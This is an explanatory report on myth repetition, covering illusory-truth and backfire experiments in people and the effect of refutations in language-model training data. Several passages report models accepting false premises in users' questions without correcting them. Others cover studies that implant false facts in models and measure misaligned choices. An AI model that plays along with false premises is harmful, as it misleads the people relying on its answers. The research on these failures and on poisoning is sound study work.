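# Myth Repetition in Human Debunking Research and in Language Model Training

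## The question and the background it needs

A refutation is a text that states a false claim in order to reject it, such as "It is a myth that we only use 10% of our brains." Psychologists have run experiments since 1977 on how repetition affects belief, and later experiments have tested whether a correction that repeats a myth can strengthen belief in it. People who assemble text for training language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have a related problem, because the web pages they collect contain both myths and many attempts to correct them.

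A myth, in this report, is a false claim that many people have met and some believe. One example is the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. Its origin is uncertain. *Brain Knowledge and the Prevalence of Neuromyths among Prospective Teachers in Greece* mentions a remark by the psychologist William James and a misquotation of Einstein as possible sources, and attributes the myth's spread to repetition in the popular media. When Herculano-Houzel surveyed the Brazilian public, 59% of participants with college degrees believed it, according to *Taking an educational psychology course improves neuroscience literacy*. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* summarises a review of 24 articles from 2012 to 2020, which put educators' average rate of belief in myths about the brain at 52.1%, with no sign of decline over the period.

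A person who reads a refutation normally understands it at once, but a week later may remember the claim and forget that it was refuted. The illusory truth effect is the tendency to judge a statement truer because one has met it before. The familiarity backfire effect is a stronger claim, that a correction can leave belief in the myth higher than if there had been no correction. The first effect can occur without the second, because repetition could raise belief a little while the correction lowers it a lot, so that belief in the myth still falls overall.

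### How a language model meets the sentence

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then train the network on next-token prediction, the task of assigning high probability to each token given the tokens before it. After "It is a myth that we only use 10% of our", the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make "brains" more probable at that point, and does the same for the correct token at every other position in the text.

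This procedure does not separately record whether the sentence is true. Only the words "It is a myth that" mark the claim as false, and the network is trained to predict those words too, then uses them as context for everything after them. A page that asserts the myth trains the network on nearly the same tokens, without those opening words. The loss calculation, which scores each prediction during training, partly shows how far the opening words lead the network to learn different things from the two pages.

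Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a broad corpus, which for commercial models includes a large share of the public web. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, stresses that pretraining is only one of several steps behind a product like ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists the preparation of training data, pretraining and post-training, which makes a pretrained model safer and easier to use. Finetuning is any further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of text. Like pretraining, it changes the model's weights. Most experiments on false claims use finetuning because it costs far less than pretraining a model from scratch.

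The refutation can also reach a model through a prompt, without any training. If a user pastes the sentence into a conversation, it affects the answers there but does not change the weights. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) therefore distinguishes the model, a particular set of weights, from an instance, which is those weights together with particular text in the context window. A prompt that persuades one instance does not affect the next one unless the developer trains on the conversation.

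Repeating a myth in a prompt and repeating it in training data act on different parts of a language model. The two kinds of experiment may look similar, but a result from one does not carry over to the other without further argument.

### What training on a refutation can leave behind

One sentence in a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens barely moves the weights. The practical question is about the aggregate effect of thousands of refutations, and there are three results worth separating:

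- The model learns that the claim is false. Asked whether people use only 10% of their brains, it answers no, and it plans and advises accordingly.
- The model learns that people make the claim. It can list the 10% figure among popular beliefs about the brain, or complete the sentence when somebody starts it.
- The model comes to answer as if the claim were true. It repeats the figure as fact, or builds on it.

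It is useful for a model to learn that people repeat a myth, because a model that has never seen the myth will have trouble recognising it when a user brings it up. The danger is that the model also learns to treat the myth as true. The training corpus alone doesn't show whether this will happen. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) notes that a model trained on internet text has probably seen both content that promotes psychological myths and content that refutes them, so its answers reflect some combination of the two.

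Models do not always distinguish a claim from a report of a claim as a careful reader would. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, a summary of research from late 2025, describes a test of 24 models on 13,000 questions, in which every model systematically failed to correct false statements that began "I believe that...". This evidence is only suggestive, because a model might leave such a statement uncorrected either because it has the fact wrong or because it treats the sentence as a report about the speaker, which needs no correction.

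### Belief as behaviour

Sorting these results requires a definition of model belief. In this report, a model believes a claim to the extent that it answers and acts as if the claim were true, across the situations where the claim matters. This definition implies nothing about inner experience.

Some researchers would object to the word "belief". *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) holds that a simple question-answering system built on a language model generates statistically likely continuations of text and does not, properly speaking, have beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria that an internal representation would have to meet before it could usefully count as a belief. Neither position rules out using "belief" as shorthand for behaviour, because a corpus builder mainly needs to know what the model will do.

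Smolin and Wilder turned the behavioural idea into a test. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains (screening patients for kidney disease, guessing hidden roles in the game Werewolf, forecasting social science experiments) and put 16 different prompts to the model about each case. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then supposed that a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision j, their main equation is

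logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where aⱼ = 1 means that the model takes the action, logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and αⱼ and βⱼ are constants estimated for each prompt. A higher z always makes the action more likely. If one number inferred from some of the answers predicts the rest, "belief" is a useful description. For the most capable models it was: the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80–95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For weaker models the predictions were much poorer.

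*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies false facts that researchers deliberately implant in language models. It looks for more than consistency, measuring the depth of a belief by whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it holds to the claim under challenge, and whether its internal representation of the claim resembles that of true statements. The first two measures provide the kind of behavioural evidence that the shorthand calls for, while the third goes beyond behaviour.

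### Why one direct question is a weak test

The easiest way to find out whether a model accepts a myth is to ask it. In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths*, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 about twenty myths on the brain and learning, including the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. For each myth, they also wrote a question from a teacher who assumed the myth was true. For the 10% claim, the teacher asked "what brain-training exercises can I use to help unlock the other 90%?"

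| How the myth reached the model | Error rate over the twenty myths, lowest to highest of the three models |
|---|---|
| As a statement to mark correct or incorrect | 26–27% |
| Inside a teacher's question that assumes it | 51–66% |
| Same question, plus a request for scientific evidence | 36–64% |
| Same question, plus a request to correct unsupported assumptions | 14–24% |

The weights were the same in every row, so the models had enough information to flag many of the myths they let pass. In the lower three rows, an answer counts as an error if the model went along with the question without flagging the problem, even if it didn't call the myth true. The difference is small for the teacher who leaves with a list of exercises. The three models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do better on these items.

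The pattern persists in newer work. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, left 37–70% of false claims unchallenged when the question presupposed the claim most strongly. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) describes one version of this as "correction suppression", in which a model corrects a false statement shown alone but complies when the same statement appears inside a routine task. The tasks in that benchmark of 300 false premises include an instruction that discourages unsolicited comments, so some of the compliance is obedience to that instruction. The wording of the falsehood matters too. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested the model Minerva-7B on 25 facts, phrasing the matching falsehood in five ways each and keeping the question constant. The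 model answered 29 of the 125 prompts wrongly, although it got all 20 control prompts with true premises right.

In all of these cases, the direct question makes the model look better than it is. It can also make a model look worse. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and trained matched copies on the true versions. Direct probes compared the probabilities of the false and true capitals as the completion of a sentence. After 1,000 false statements per country, the false capital was more probable 95.8–100% of the time. The researchers then had each model play a guessing game. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule used the answers to choose one of eight cities. The rule chose the false capital in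 only 2.7–21.3% of games.

Some of that gap reflects poor play, since the smallest model picked the right city only 56.5% of the time even after truthful training. Poor play doesn't explain the gap for Qwen3.5-9B, which preferred the false capital on 99.6% of direct probes but still picked the true one in 96.1% of games. An auditor who used only the direct probe would have called the false belief total, while one who used only the game would hardly have noticed it.

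Tian and Rizoiu also retrained poisoned copies of one model on the true capitals. The copies went back to preferring the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but they won only 10.8% of games, below the 12.5% expected by chance. Copies without the false training won 88.4% after the same retraining. The result comes from three runs of a single model, and the false statements had replaced the true ones. The damage was much milder when the false statements stood beside the true ones, with 82.7% accuracy after correction. Web text is closer to this second arrangement.

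One result does support simply asking the model. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, a single request for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, though it gave much less for weak models. Their questions concerned a patient, a player or an experiment described in the prompt, and none of them took the answer for granted, so the finding does not apply to the teacher with her brain exercises. It does suggest that a neutral, direct question to a strong model is decent evidence about other neutral questions. A test of whether training on refutations did harm still needs tasks that use the myth as well as questions about it.

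### The choice facing a corpus builder

Someone who finds the 10% myth throughout a training corpus can remove every mention of it, remove only the pages that assert it and keep the refutations, or keep everything and add labels.

*A Survey on Proactive Defense Strategies Against Misinformation in Large Language Models* (2025) argues for removing false claims from training data, because a model's factual reliability depends on the truth of that data. But a filter has to distinguish text that asserts a claim from text that only mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on replies that people had written to correct misinformation. GPT-4 labelled 10.21% of these corrections as misinformation, and an older classifier built to detect fake news labelled 97.93% as misinformation. Newer models probably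 do better than GPT-4 did, but a filter that has to run over billions of pages usually has to be small and cheap to run. A builder who tries to remove myths may therefore remove their refutations too, and keeping only the refutations requires the same distinction.

Removing myths from training data may also help less than adding accurate text. The closest comparison concerns text about AI systems, not myths. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models pretrained with and without ordinary web discussion of AI, measuring how often each chose misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with what its developers intend. On one set of questions, filtering out that discussion lowered the rate from 40% to 22%, while adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered it to 6%. It is far from certain that myths work similarly, but if they do, a corpus with many plain statements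 of the truth could help more than one with the errors removed.

Labels avoid the deletion problem. A builder can attach a source tag, which marks where a text comes from or how reliable it is. Another option is conditional pretraining, in which the model trains on text that always follows a label, so that whoever runs the model later can choose the label. Whether labels help with myths depends on how a model resolves conflicting claims in its training data. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the frequency of each claim and the apparent trustworthiness of its source both matter. A tag can help if apparent trustworthiness has a large effect. If frequency matters much more, tagging the myth will change little, and the builder has to remove it or include more text that contradicts it than repeats it.

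## Experiments on repeated statements from 1977 to 2026

Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino published the first experiment on repetition and belief in 1977. They chose plausible statements that few participants would know to be true or false, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", which is true, and "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials", which is false (the capybara is a rodent). Participants rated the truth of a list of such statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements were repeated in later sessions, and others were new each time. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) reports that participants rated the repeated statements as truer in each session than in the one before, and that the rise did not depend on whether the statements were true.

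Most later experiments use a shorter design. In an exposure phase, participants read statements, often while doing an unrelated task such as rating how interesting each one is. In a test phase, minutes to several weeks later, they rate the truth of a mixture of old and new statements. Experimenters measure the illusory truth effect as the average rating of the repeated statements minus the average rating of the new ones. They usually vary which statements each participant sees twice, so the difference can't come from some statements being more believable. More recently, researchers have tried the same design on language models.

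### The size of the effect

Experiments use different rating scales. To combine them, researchers express the effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings spread around their average. Hedges' g, the measure in the largest recent review, is

g = c · (M_repeated − M_new) / SD,

where each M is an average rating, SD is the combined standard deviation of the two sets of ratings, and c is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples.

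In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) asked British adults to rate trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). Immediately after the exposure phase, repeated statements averaged 4.80 (SD 1.54) and new ones 4.12 (SD 1.36). Dividing the difference of 0.68 by the combined standard deviation of about 1.45 gives a g of about 0.47. A g of 0.37 would be a gap of about half a point on the same scale, and if the ratings followed a bell curve, the average repeated statement would score higher than about 64% of new ones.

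The effect size depends heavily on which standard deviation is used to calculate it. Hassan and Barber found a similar gap, 0.73 points on a six-point scale, but reported an effect size of 1.00. Their figure comes from a paired test on participants' averages, which vary much less than single ratings. Large effect sizes from individual experiments should therefore be interpreted with some care.

In 2010, Dechêne and colleagues published the first meta-analysis, which pooled 51 studies. They found an effect of about 0.5 standard deviations when comparing repeated statements with new ones, and 0.39 when comparing ratings of the same statement at its first and second appearance. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, planned to update this work but gave up on a new meta-analysis because too many papers lacked the necessary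 statistics. The 2010 team had found no standard deviations in 23 of its 51 studies and had filled them in from the other studies.

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies from 1977 to 2025, with 31,184 participants and 366 effect sizes. Small studies tended to show larger effects than large ones, as would happen if researchers had left small studies with null results unpublished. To correct for this, they modelled how effect size changed with sampling error and estimated the effect for a study with no sampling error. The corrected estimate was g = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44.

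Because some statistics were still missing, Ye and colleagues had to estimate the standard deviations for 136 of the 366 effect sizes, and g ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on how they did so. They also warn that the correction becomes less accurate when studies differ as much as these do. Neither problem casts much doubt on the existence of the effect, but 0.37 is an average over very different experiments, and some of their conditions matter more than the average does.

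### What makes the effect larger or smaller

A moderator is a feature of a study that is associated with a larger or smaller effect. The table gives the average g for the moderators where Ye and colleagues found a significant difference. These averages do not adjust for other differences between the studies.

| Moderator | Condition | g | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task at first exposure | Judging whether each statement is true | 0.10 | 78 |
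| | Unrelated task | 0.42 | 213 |
| | Only reading or listening | 0.47 | 73 |
| Sign of truth or falsity at first exposure | Marked as false | −0.18 | 40 |
| | No mark | 0.43 | 287 |
| | Marked as true | 0.70 | 33 |
| Type of item | News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| | Ordinary statements | 0.41 | 309 |
| | Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 12 |
| Time to read at first exposure | Participant's own pace | 0.34 | 179 |
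| | 5 seconds or less | 0.39 | 77 |
| | More than 5 seconds | 0.48 | 92 |
| Delay before the test | None | 0.46 | 135 |
| | Within a day | 0.33 | 138 |
| | Up to a week | 0.36 | 47 |
| | More than a week | 0.25 | 41 |

The effect nearly disappears when participants judge the truth of each statement as they first read it. After adjustment for the other moderators, the effect size (g) was 0.32 lower with this task than with an unrelated task, and 0.46 lower than with plain reading. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found the same contrast in two experiments with product claims. Participants who only read the claims at first later rated them as truer than new ones, while those who judged the claims' truth as they first read them later rated old and new claims as equally true.

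Bell and colleagues also varied how many of the claims were labeled as advertising rather than attributed to scientific studies. Reading mostly advertising gives participants a reason to distrust claims that feel familiar, but the mix of labels did not affect either result. Judging truth early may also protect participants only briefly. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which the protection wore off after about two days.

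Cues that a statement is true or false, which Ye and colleagues call veracity cues, had the largest influence. These include labels, qualifying phrases such as "it is unlikely that", information that a source is unreliable, and feedback after the statement. Participants later rated statements they had seen with a cue of falsity as *less* true than statements they had never seen. After adjustment for the other moderators, a cue of falsity lowered g by 0.66 compared with no cue, and a cue of truth raised it by 0.20. The increase was no longer significant under one method of filling in missing data.

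Among cues that a statement was false, feedback at the end of the exposure phase lowered g the most (by 1.12), followed by immediate feedback (0.91), information about an unreliable source (0.73), and qualifying phrases (0.57). Labels had no reliable effect. Each of these estimates rests on between 2 and 16 effect sizes, so the ranking is tentative. The wording of a label may matter, since Ye and colleagues cite one study in which a plain "false" label eliminated the effect while a note that fact-checkers disputed the claim did little.

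This is encouraging for anyone who writes refutations, because "It is a myth that" is a qualifying phrase of this kind. However, Ye and colleagues had too little data to test whether false cues weaken over time, and Hassan and Barber cite an experiment in which the effect persisted even though a qualifier accompanying the original statement cast doubt on it. Experiments on corrections that repeat a myth are a more direct test.

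A general warning that some statements might be false made no significant difference, whether it came before the exposure phase or before the test phase. The average g was 0.34 with a warning before exposure and 0.44 without one. This null result is weak because many published studies did not make clear whether participants had received a warning. Ye and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which a warning before the first exposure did reduce the effect.

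The smaller effect for headlines has at least two plausible explanations. Researchers select trivia statements for ambiguity but often don't do so with headlines, and people may read anything that looks like a social media post more sceptically. The effect was larger when reading times were longer, but this result also weakened under some methods of filling in the missing data.

Several other features did not significantly change the effect, including whether participants took part online or in person and whether they read or heard the statements. The effect was 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, which was also not a significant difference. Paraphrases produced an effect at least as large as exact repetition did, although only 16 effect sizes came from paraphrases. Rewording a myth while keeping its meaning therefore probably doesn't avoid the effect. Together, the moderators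 accounted for about 37% of the variation between studies.

### Why repetition raises belief

The most common explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. A sentence is easier to read the second time, and people treat that ease as a sign that the sentence is true. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that people are more sensitive to the feeling of ease than to its cause. One reviewer in the *Peer Review File* for the 2026 meta-analysis pointed out that relying on ease is often reasonable, since claims that are coherent, widely accepted or consistent with what a person knows tend to be easier to process. People err when they don't notice that the ease has an irrelevant cause, such as having read the sentence last week.

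Two findings beyond the ordinary repetition effect support this account. People rate statements as truer when the font is easy to read or the speaker is easy to understand. The illusory truth effect can also reverse when participants learn to associate ease with falsehood. However, experiments that use visual contrast to make statements easier or harder to read have given mixed results.

Unkelbach and Rom proposed the referential theory, in which a statement such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days" connects several concepts in memory, and each encounter strengthens those connections. The statement then feels coherent, which makes it easier to read. Under this theory, repeating the same concepts should not make a second statement seem truer if it contradicts the first. Ye and colleagues suggest that the theory could also explain why an early truth judgement reduces the effect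 of repetition, if judging a claim false leaves a connection in memory that counts against it.

Other explanations hold that people believe a claim partly because they recognize it or because it feels familiar. According to the source dissociation account, people remember a claim but forget where they met it, and so credit it to a more reliable source. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert made the more radical proposal that people initially believe every idea they consider and need a further step to reject it. *Illusory implications* contrasts this proposal with the fluency account. If Gilbert is right, people who read a refutation briefly believe the myth before rejecting it.

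These explanations overlap, and Ye and colleagues say that their moderators do not test them against each other. Varying the delay after the first exposure offers a better test. If the effect depends on ease, recognition or familiarity, it should shrink as the delay gets longer. If it depends on source dissociation, it should grow, because people forget where a claim came from.

### More repetitions and longer delays

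The 2010 meta-analysis found no relationship between delay and the size of the effect, but it mostly compared different studies with different participants and materials. Henderson, Simons and Barr tested the same people at four delays. Their study was a registered report, so a journal reviewed and accepted the plan before they collected the data. Participants sorted 64 statements by topic, then rated how true statements seemed immediately, a day, a week and a month later. Each test used 16 of the original statements and 16 new ones, and no statement appeared in more than one test. The analysis included 567 people.

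| Delay | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| 1 day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| 1 week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| 1 month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

The effect was still statistically significant after a month, at about a fifth of its initial size. This decline fits explanations based on ease, recognition and familiarity, and counts against source dissociation as the main cause. It also counts against the idea that people discount the feeling of ease when they notice the repetition. They should notice it most in the immediate test, but the effect was largest there. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on short delays. Nadarevic and Erdfelder found no effect after ten minutes but a clear one after a week, while Silva and colleagues found a larger effect after a few minutes than after a week. Differences in materials and tasks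 may explain the conflict, but the registered report is the strongest single piece of evidence on delay.

Hassan and Barber tested how the number of repetitions affects how true a statement seems. In their second experiment, 57 participants rated how interesting they found trivia statements that appeared 1, 9, 18 or 27 times. A week later, they rated the truth of those statements and of new ones on a six-point scale. The average rating was 3.64 for new statements, 4.26 after one exposure, 4.78 after nine, 4.72 after 18 and 4.87 after 27. The first exposure raised the average by 0.62 points, the next eight by a total of 0.52, and the final 18 by 0.09.

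Hassan and Barber describe this growth as logarithmic because ratings correlated better with the logarithm of the number of repetitions than with the number itself. However, the average ratings level off faster than a logarithm would. On the curve Hassan and Barber used, the logarithm of one plus the number of repetitions, going from 9 to 27 exposures should raise ratings about one and a half times as much as the first exposure did, but it raised them only about a seventh as much. A curve that approaches a ceiling fits the data better, and Hassan and Barber also note that ratings seem to flatten after nine repetitions.

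This suggests that one more mention of a famous myth, such as the 10% claim about the brain, would add little belief among people who have already heard it many times. Belief could rise more among people who first encounter the myth in a refutation. This is an extrapolation, since Hassan and Barber used only true statements chosen to be unfamiliar. Repetition can also make readers suspicious. In an experiment by Koch and Zerback, a newspaper interview repeated the claim that microcredits had reduced poverty up to seven times. Repetition raised belief in the claim, but it also made readers see an attempt at persuasion and trust the speaker less, which pushed belief back down.

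### Claims that people know to be false

Most of these experiments use obscure trivia, and researchers long assumed that the effect depended on people not knowing the facts. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found that repetition raised truth ratings even when participants knew better, which they called knowledge neglect. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* describes the data from their second experiment, in which 39 participants marked 176 statements as true or false. Half were true, half were likely to be familiar according to general knowledge norms, and participants had seen half in an earlier exposure phase.

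Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how a participant reaches an answer. Both use three probabilities: K, that the participant retrieves the relevant knowledge; F, that the participant relies on the ease that comes from repetition and answers "true"; and G, that a participant who has to guess guesses "true". The models differ in what comes first. If knowledge comes first, ease matters only when knowledge fails, and the probability of calling a false statement true is

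(1 − K) · [F + (1 − F) · G].

If ease comes first, the participant consults knowledge only when not relying on ease, and the probability is

F + (1 − F) · (1 − K) · G.

Suppose K is 0.6, F is 0.2 and G is 0.4. Without repetition (F = 0), both models predict that the participant will accept 16% of false statements. With repetition, the knowledge-first model predicts 21% and the ease-first model predicts 33%. The gap is always K × F, so it is largest for claims that people know well. The models make identical predictions for true statements, so only false statements can distinguish them. In the 2015 experiment, the ease-first model fitted the data and the knowledge-first model did not.

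Later work has made this conclusion less secure. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in December 2025, revisits the ease-first model and the role of prior knowledge. In *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, Schmidt and Heck (2026) question an assumption of the models compared in 2015, that people know false statements to be false as often as they know true statements to be true. This is doubtful because it is easier to confirm that the Pacific is the largest ocean than to reject the claim that the Atlantic is. When Schmidt and Heck allowed the two kinds of knowledge to differ, the knowledge-first model also fitted the 2015 data. Its estimate of K was 0.68 for the supposedly known true statements and only 0.26 for the supposedly known false ones. On this reading, participants often lacked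 the knowledge that they were supposed to be ignoring.

Schmidt and Heck then ran three experiments of their own, with 170, 208 and 240 participants. To separate guessing from the other processes, they told some participants that most of the statements were true and others that most were false. When they pooled all participants' answers, the ease-first model did best in each experiment, though only slightly in the first. When they allowed individuals to differ, the knowledge-first model with separate knowledge for true and false statements did best in the first two experiments and the ease-first model did best in the third. F is supposed to capture only the effect of repetition, but in the second experiment it rose from 0.05 to 0.22 when participants believed that most statements were true, so it must capture something besides ease of processing.

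The dispute over how repetition and knowledge interact leaves the basic finding largely intact. Fazio (2020), in *Repetition increases Perceived Truth even for Known Falsehoods*, corrected a separate flaw in earlier studies by measuring what participants knew before the experiment instead of afterwards, and again found that repetition made known falsehoods seem truer. The effect may have a limit, since Ye and colleagues note that repetition does not reliably make very implausible statements seem truer.

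Schmidt and Heck tested falsehoods that most people can identify. In their raw data, participants accepted 15–29% of these when they were new and 21–44% when they had seen them once before. The increase ranged from 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the experiment and on what participants had been told about the proportion of true statements.

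## The flu flyer and the search for a familiarity backfire effect

In the experiments that Ye and colleagues pooled, marking a statement as false usually outweighed the effect of repeating it, but they could not tell how long that lasts. If people forget the mark sooner than the claim, a refutation could reduce belief in the claim at first but increase it a week later. The main worry about this familiarity backfire effect dates from two studies in 2005 and 2007.

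### Where the worry came from

Skurnik, Yoon, Park and Schwarz (2005) showed younger and older adults a list of health claims and told them which ones were valid. They warned participants once about some invalid claims and several times about others. Three days later, the older adults were more likely to remember an invalid claim as valid if they had read the warning several times rather than once. This did not happen after 30 minutes, or among the younger adults.

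The design could not establish that warning people about a claim makes them more likely to believe it, though the results seemed to suggest this. Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017) point out in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information* that nobody rated the claims beforehand and no group went without warnings, so the experiment could only compare several warnings with one. In addition, all of the claims were true, and Skurnik and colleagues had labelled some of them invalid without giving a reason. Participants who had some idea that a claim was true therefore had grounds to distrust the label, whatever the effect of familiarity.

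The better-known study used a flyer about the flu vaccine. Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz never published it, and other researchers know it from a 2007 chapter by Schwarz, Sanna, Skurnik and Yoon. Some participants read a "myths vs. facts" flyer, which confirmed true claims about the vaccine and refuted false ones. Others read a facts-only flyer or no flyer. Immediately after reading the "myths vs. facts" flyer, people could reliably tell the myths from the facts. Thirty minutes later they mistook 15% of the myths for facts, but only 2% of the facts for myths. Their attitudes to the vaccine were also less favourable than those of people who had read no flyer.

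This fitted a common account of memory, which distinguishes two ways of retrieving information. Familiarity is fast and automatic, but gives only a sense of having met the claim before. Recollection takes effort and brings back the context, such as who made the claim or that somebody refuted it. On this account, a reader of a refutation stores the claim with a "negation tag", a note in memory that the claim is not true. Someone who relies on familiarity alone retrieves the claim without the tag. Recollection fades faster than familiarity and weakens more with age, so the risk of mistaking a refuted claim for a true one should be greatest among older people and after a delay.

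In 2011 Cook and Lewandowsky included the flyer study in the *Debunking Handbook*, a guide to correcting misinformation. In a passage that Lewandowsky later quoted on the website Shaping Tomorrow's World, they wrote that "the debunking reinforced the myths" and advised readers to avoid "mentioning the myth altogether while correcting it". By this advice, a communicator should write that vaccinations save many lives instead of writing that it is a myth that vaccines cause autism.

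Later accounts overstated the finding. *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, a paper on building support for childhood vaccination, reported that "most people" had difficulty telling the myths from the facts after 30 minutes, although the reported error rate was 15%. According to the handbook, some people "scored worse after reading the flyer", implying that they would have done better without it. However, Swire and colleagues note that nobody has reported how many of the myths the group without a flyer accepted. If that group accepted 40% of them, the flyer helped a lot, because its readers accepted only 15%, but if the group accepted 10%, the flyer did harm.

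The result on attitudes did have a comparison group, but attitudes toward the vaccine are different from belief in myths about it. People can come to believe a myth less and still like the vaccine less, for instance because the flyer reminded them of a controversy. Swire and colleagues also suggest a worldview backfire effect, in which people defend a position they care about when a correction challenges it. A study of a flyer on one contentious topic cannot separate that effect from the effect of familiarity.

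### Two baselines

Some researchers have used the word "backfire" whenever people later mistake myths for facts more often than facts for myths. Swire and colleagues reserve it for cases in which belief ends up higher than it would have been without the correction. There are two ways to estimate that level. Researchers can ask people what they believe before the correction, or they can ask a comparable group that never received it. Write B(t) for the average belief at time t after the correction, B(0) for belief just before it, and N(t) for belief at the same time in the uncorrected group. A correction has backfired if

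B(t) > B(0) or B(t) > N(t).

N(t) comes from people who did not read the correction. Most of them will have come across a well-known myth at some point, but none will have seen an unfamiliar claim.

The following numbers are invented, and use a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true).

| Group | Before | Just after the correction | One week later | Three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
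| Read the correction | 6.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Did not read it | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

By the third week, belief in the myth is twice what it was right after the correction, but it is still one point lower than at the start and one point lower than among people who did not read the correction. The correction has lost about 70% of its effect without doing any harm. A researcher who measured belief only after the correction would see a steep rise and might call it a backfire. For a claim that people had never met, the threshold is the rating given by people who know nothing about it and have to guess. If they rate it at 4.5, a correction that leaves readers at 4.5 after a week has faded completely, and one that leaves them at 5.0 has backfired.

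The two baselines, an earlier rating and a comparison group, can give different results. People's answers may drift when researchers ask the same questions twice, and in a before-and-after comparison that drift looks like an effect of the correction. Rating a claim beforehand also exposes participants to it once more, which matters in a study of repetition. A comparison group avoids both problems if the two groups start out alike, which is hard to guarantee in small samples. Experiments that use both baselines provide stronger evidence.

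A fading correction also differs from the continued influence effect, in which people keep relying on misinformation after a correction, though less than they would without one. Psychologists usually study this effect with a short news story that gives the cause of an event and later withdraws it. In a review of such work, Swire and colleagues report that a simple retraction typically halves the number of times people refer to the withdrawn cause. One explanation is that people prefer a complete but wrong account to an incomplete one.

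Lewandowsky gives the example of Listerine, whose makers advertised the mouthwash for more than 50 years as a remedy for colds and sore throats. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered them to correct the claim, and they spent $10 million on corrective advertising over 16 months. More than half of consumers still said the supposed medicinal effects were a key reason for buying it. The correction was weak, but there is no sign that it made more people believe the claim.

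### Corrections of familiar myths

Swire and colleagues designed their experiments to give a backfire effect a good chance of appearing. They collected 20 myths that most people in a pilot study had heard and found moderately believable, such as the claim that liars give themselves away through physical signs, and 20 less familiar facts. Participants rated each statement from 0 to 10, and immediately afterwards read an explanation of whether it was true. Half of the explanations were brief and stated the myth twice more, so participants saw it three times in all. The others repeated the myth once and added three or four sentences on why it was wrong or where it came from.

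The first experiment tested 93 students, who rated the statements again immediately, 30 minutes later or a week later. They also answered questions that required them to use the myth, such as what percentage of lies FBI detectives can catch by watching for physical signs. The myths' average rating was 6.03 before the corrections. It fell sharply immediately afterwards and had risen partway back after a week, but stayed below the starting level. Answers to the indirect questions showed the same pattern. Only one of the 20 myths, that "cancer screening is greatly beneficial", ended with a higher average rating than it began with, going from 5.04 to 5.33 a week after a brief correction.

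The second experiment repeated the test with 109 adults aged 50 to 87 and added a delay of three weeks. Average belief in the myths again stayed below its starting level at every delay. Participants aged 65 and over kept less of the benefit than those aged 50 to 64. Detailed explanations worked better than brief ones over longer delays, but not among the oldest participants.

These experiments had no uncorrected group, and with about 30 people at each delay they could have missed a small backfire on a few myths. They are less likely to have missed a large one, because average belief in the myths stayed below its starting level throughout. However, three weeks is short compared with the years over which people encounter a popular myth, and belief was still rising back towards its starting level at the last test.

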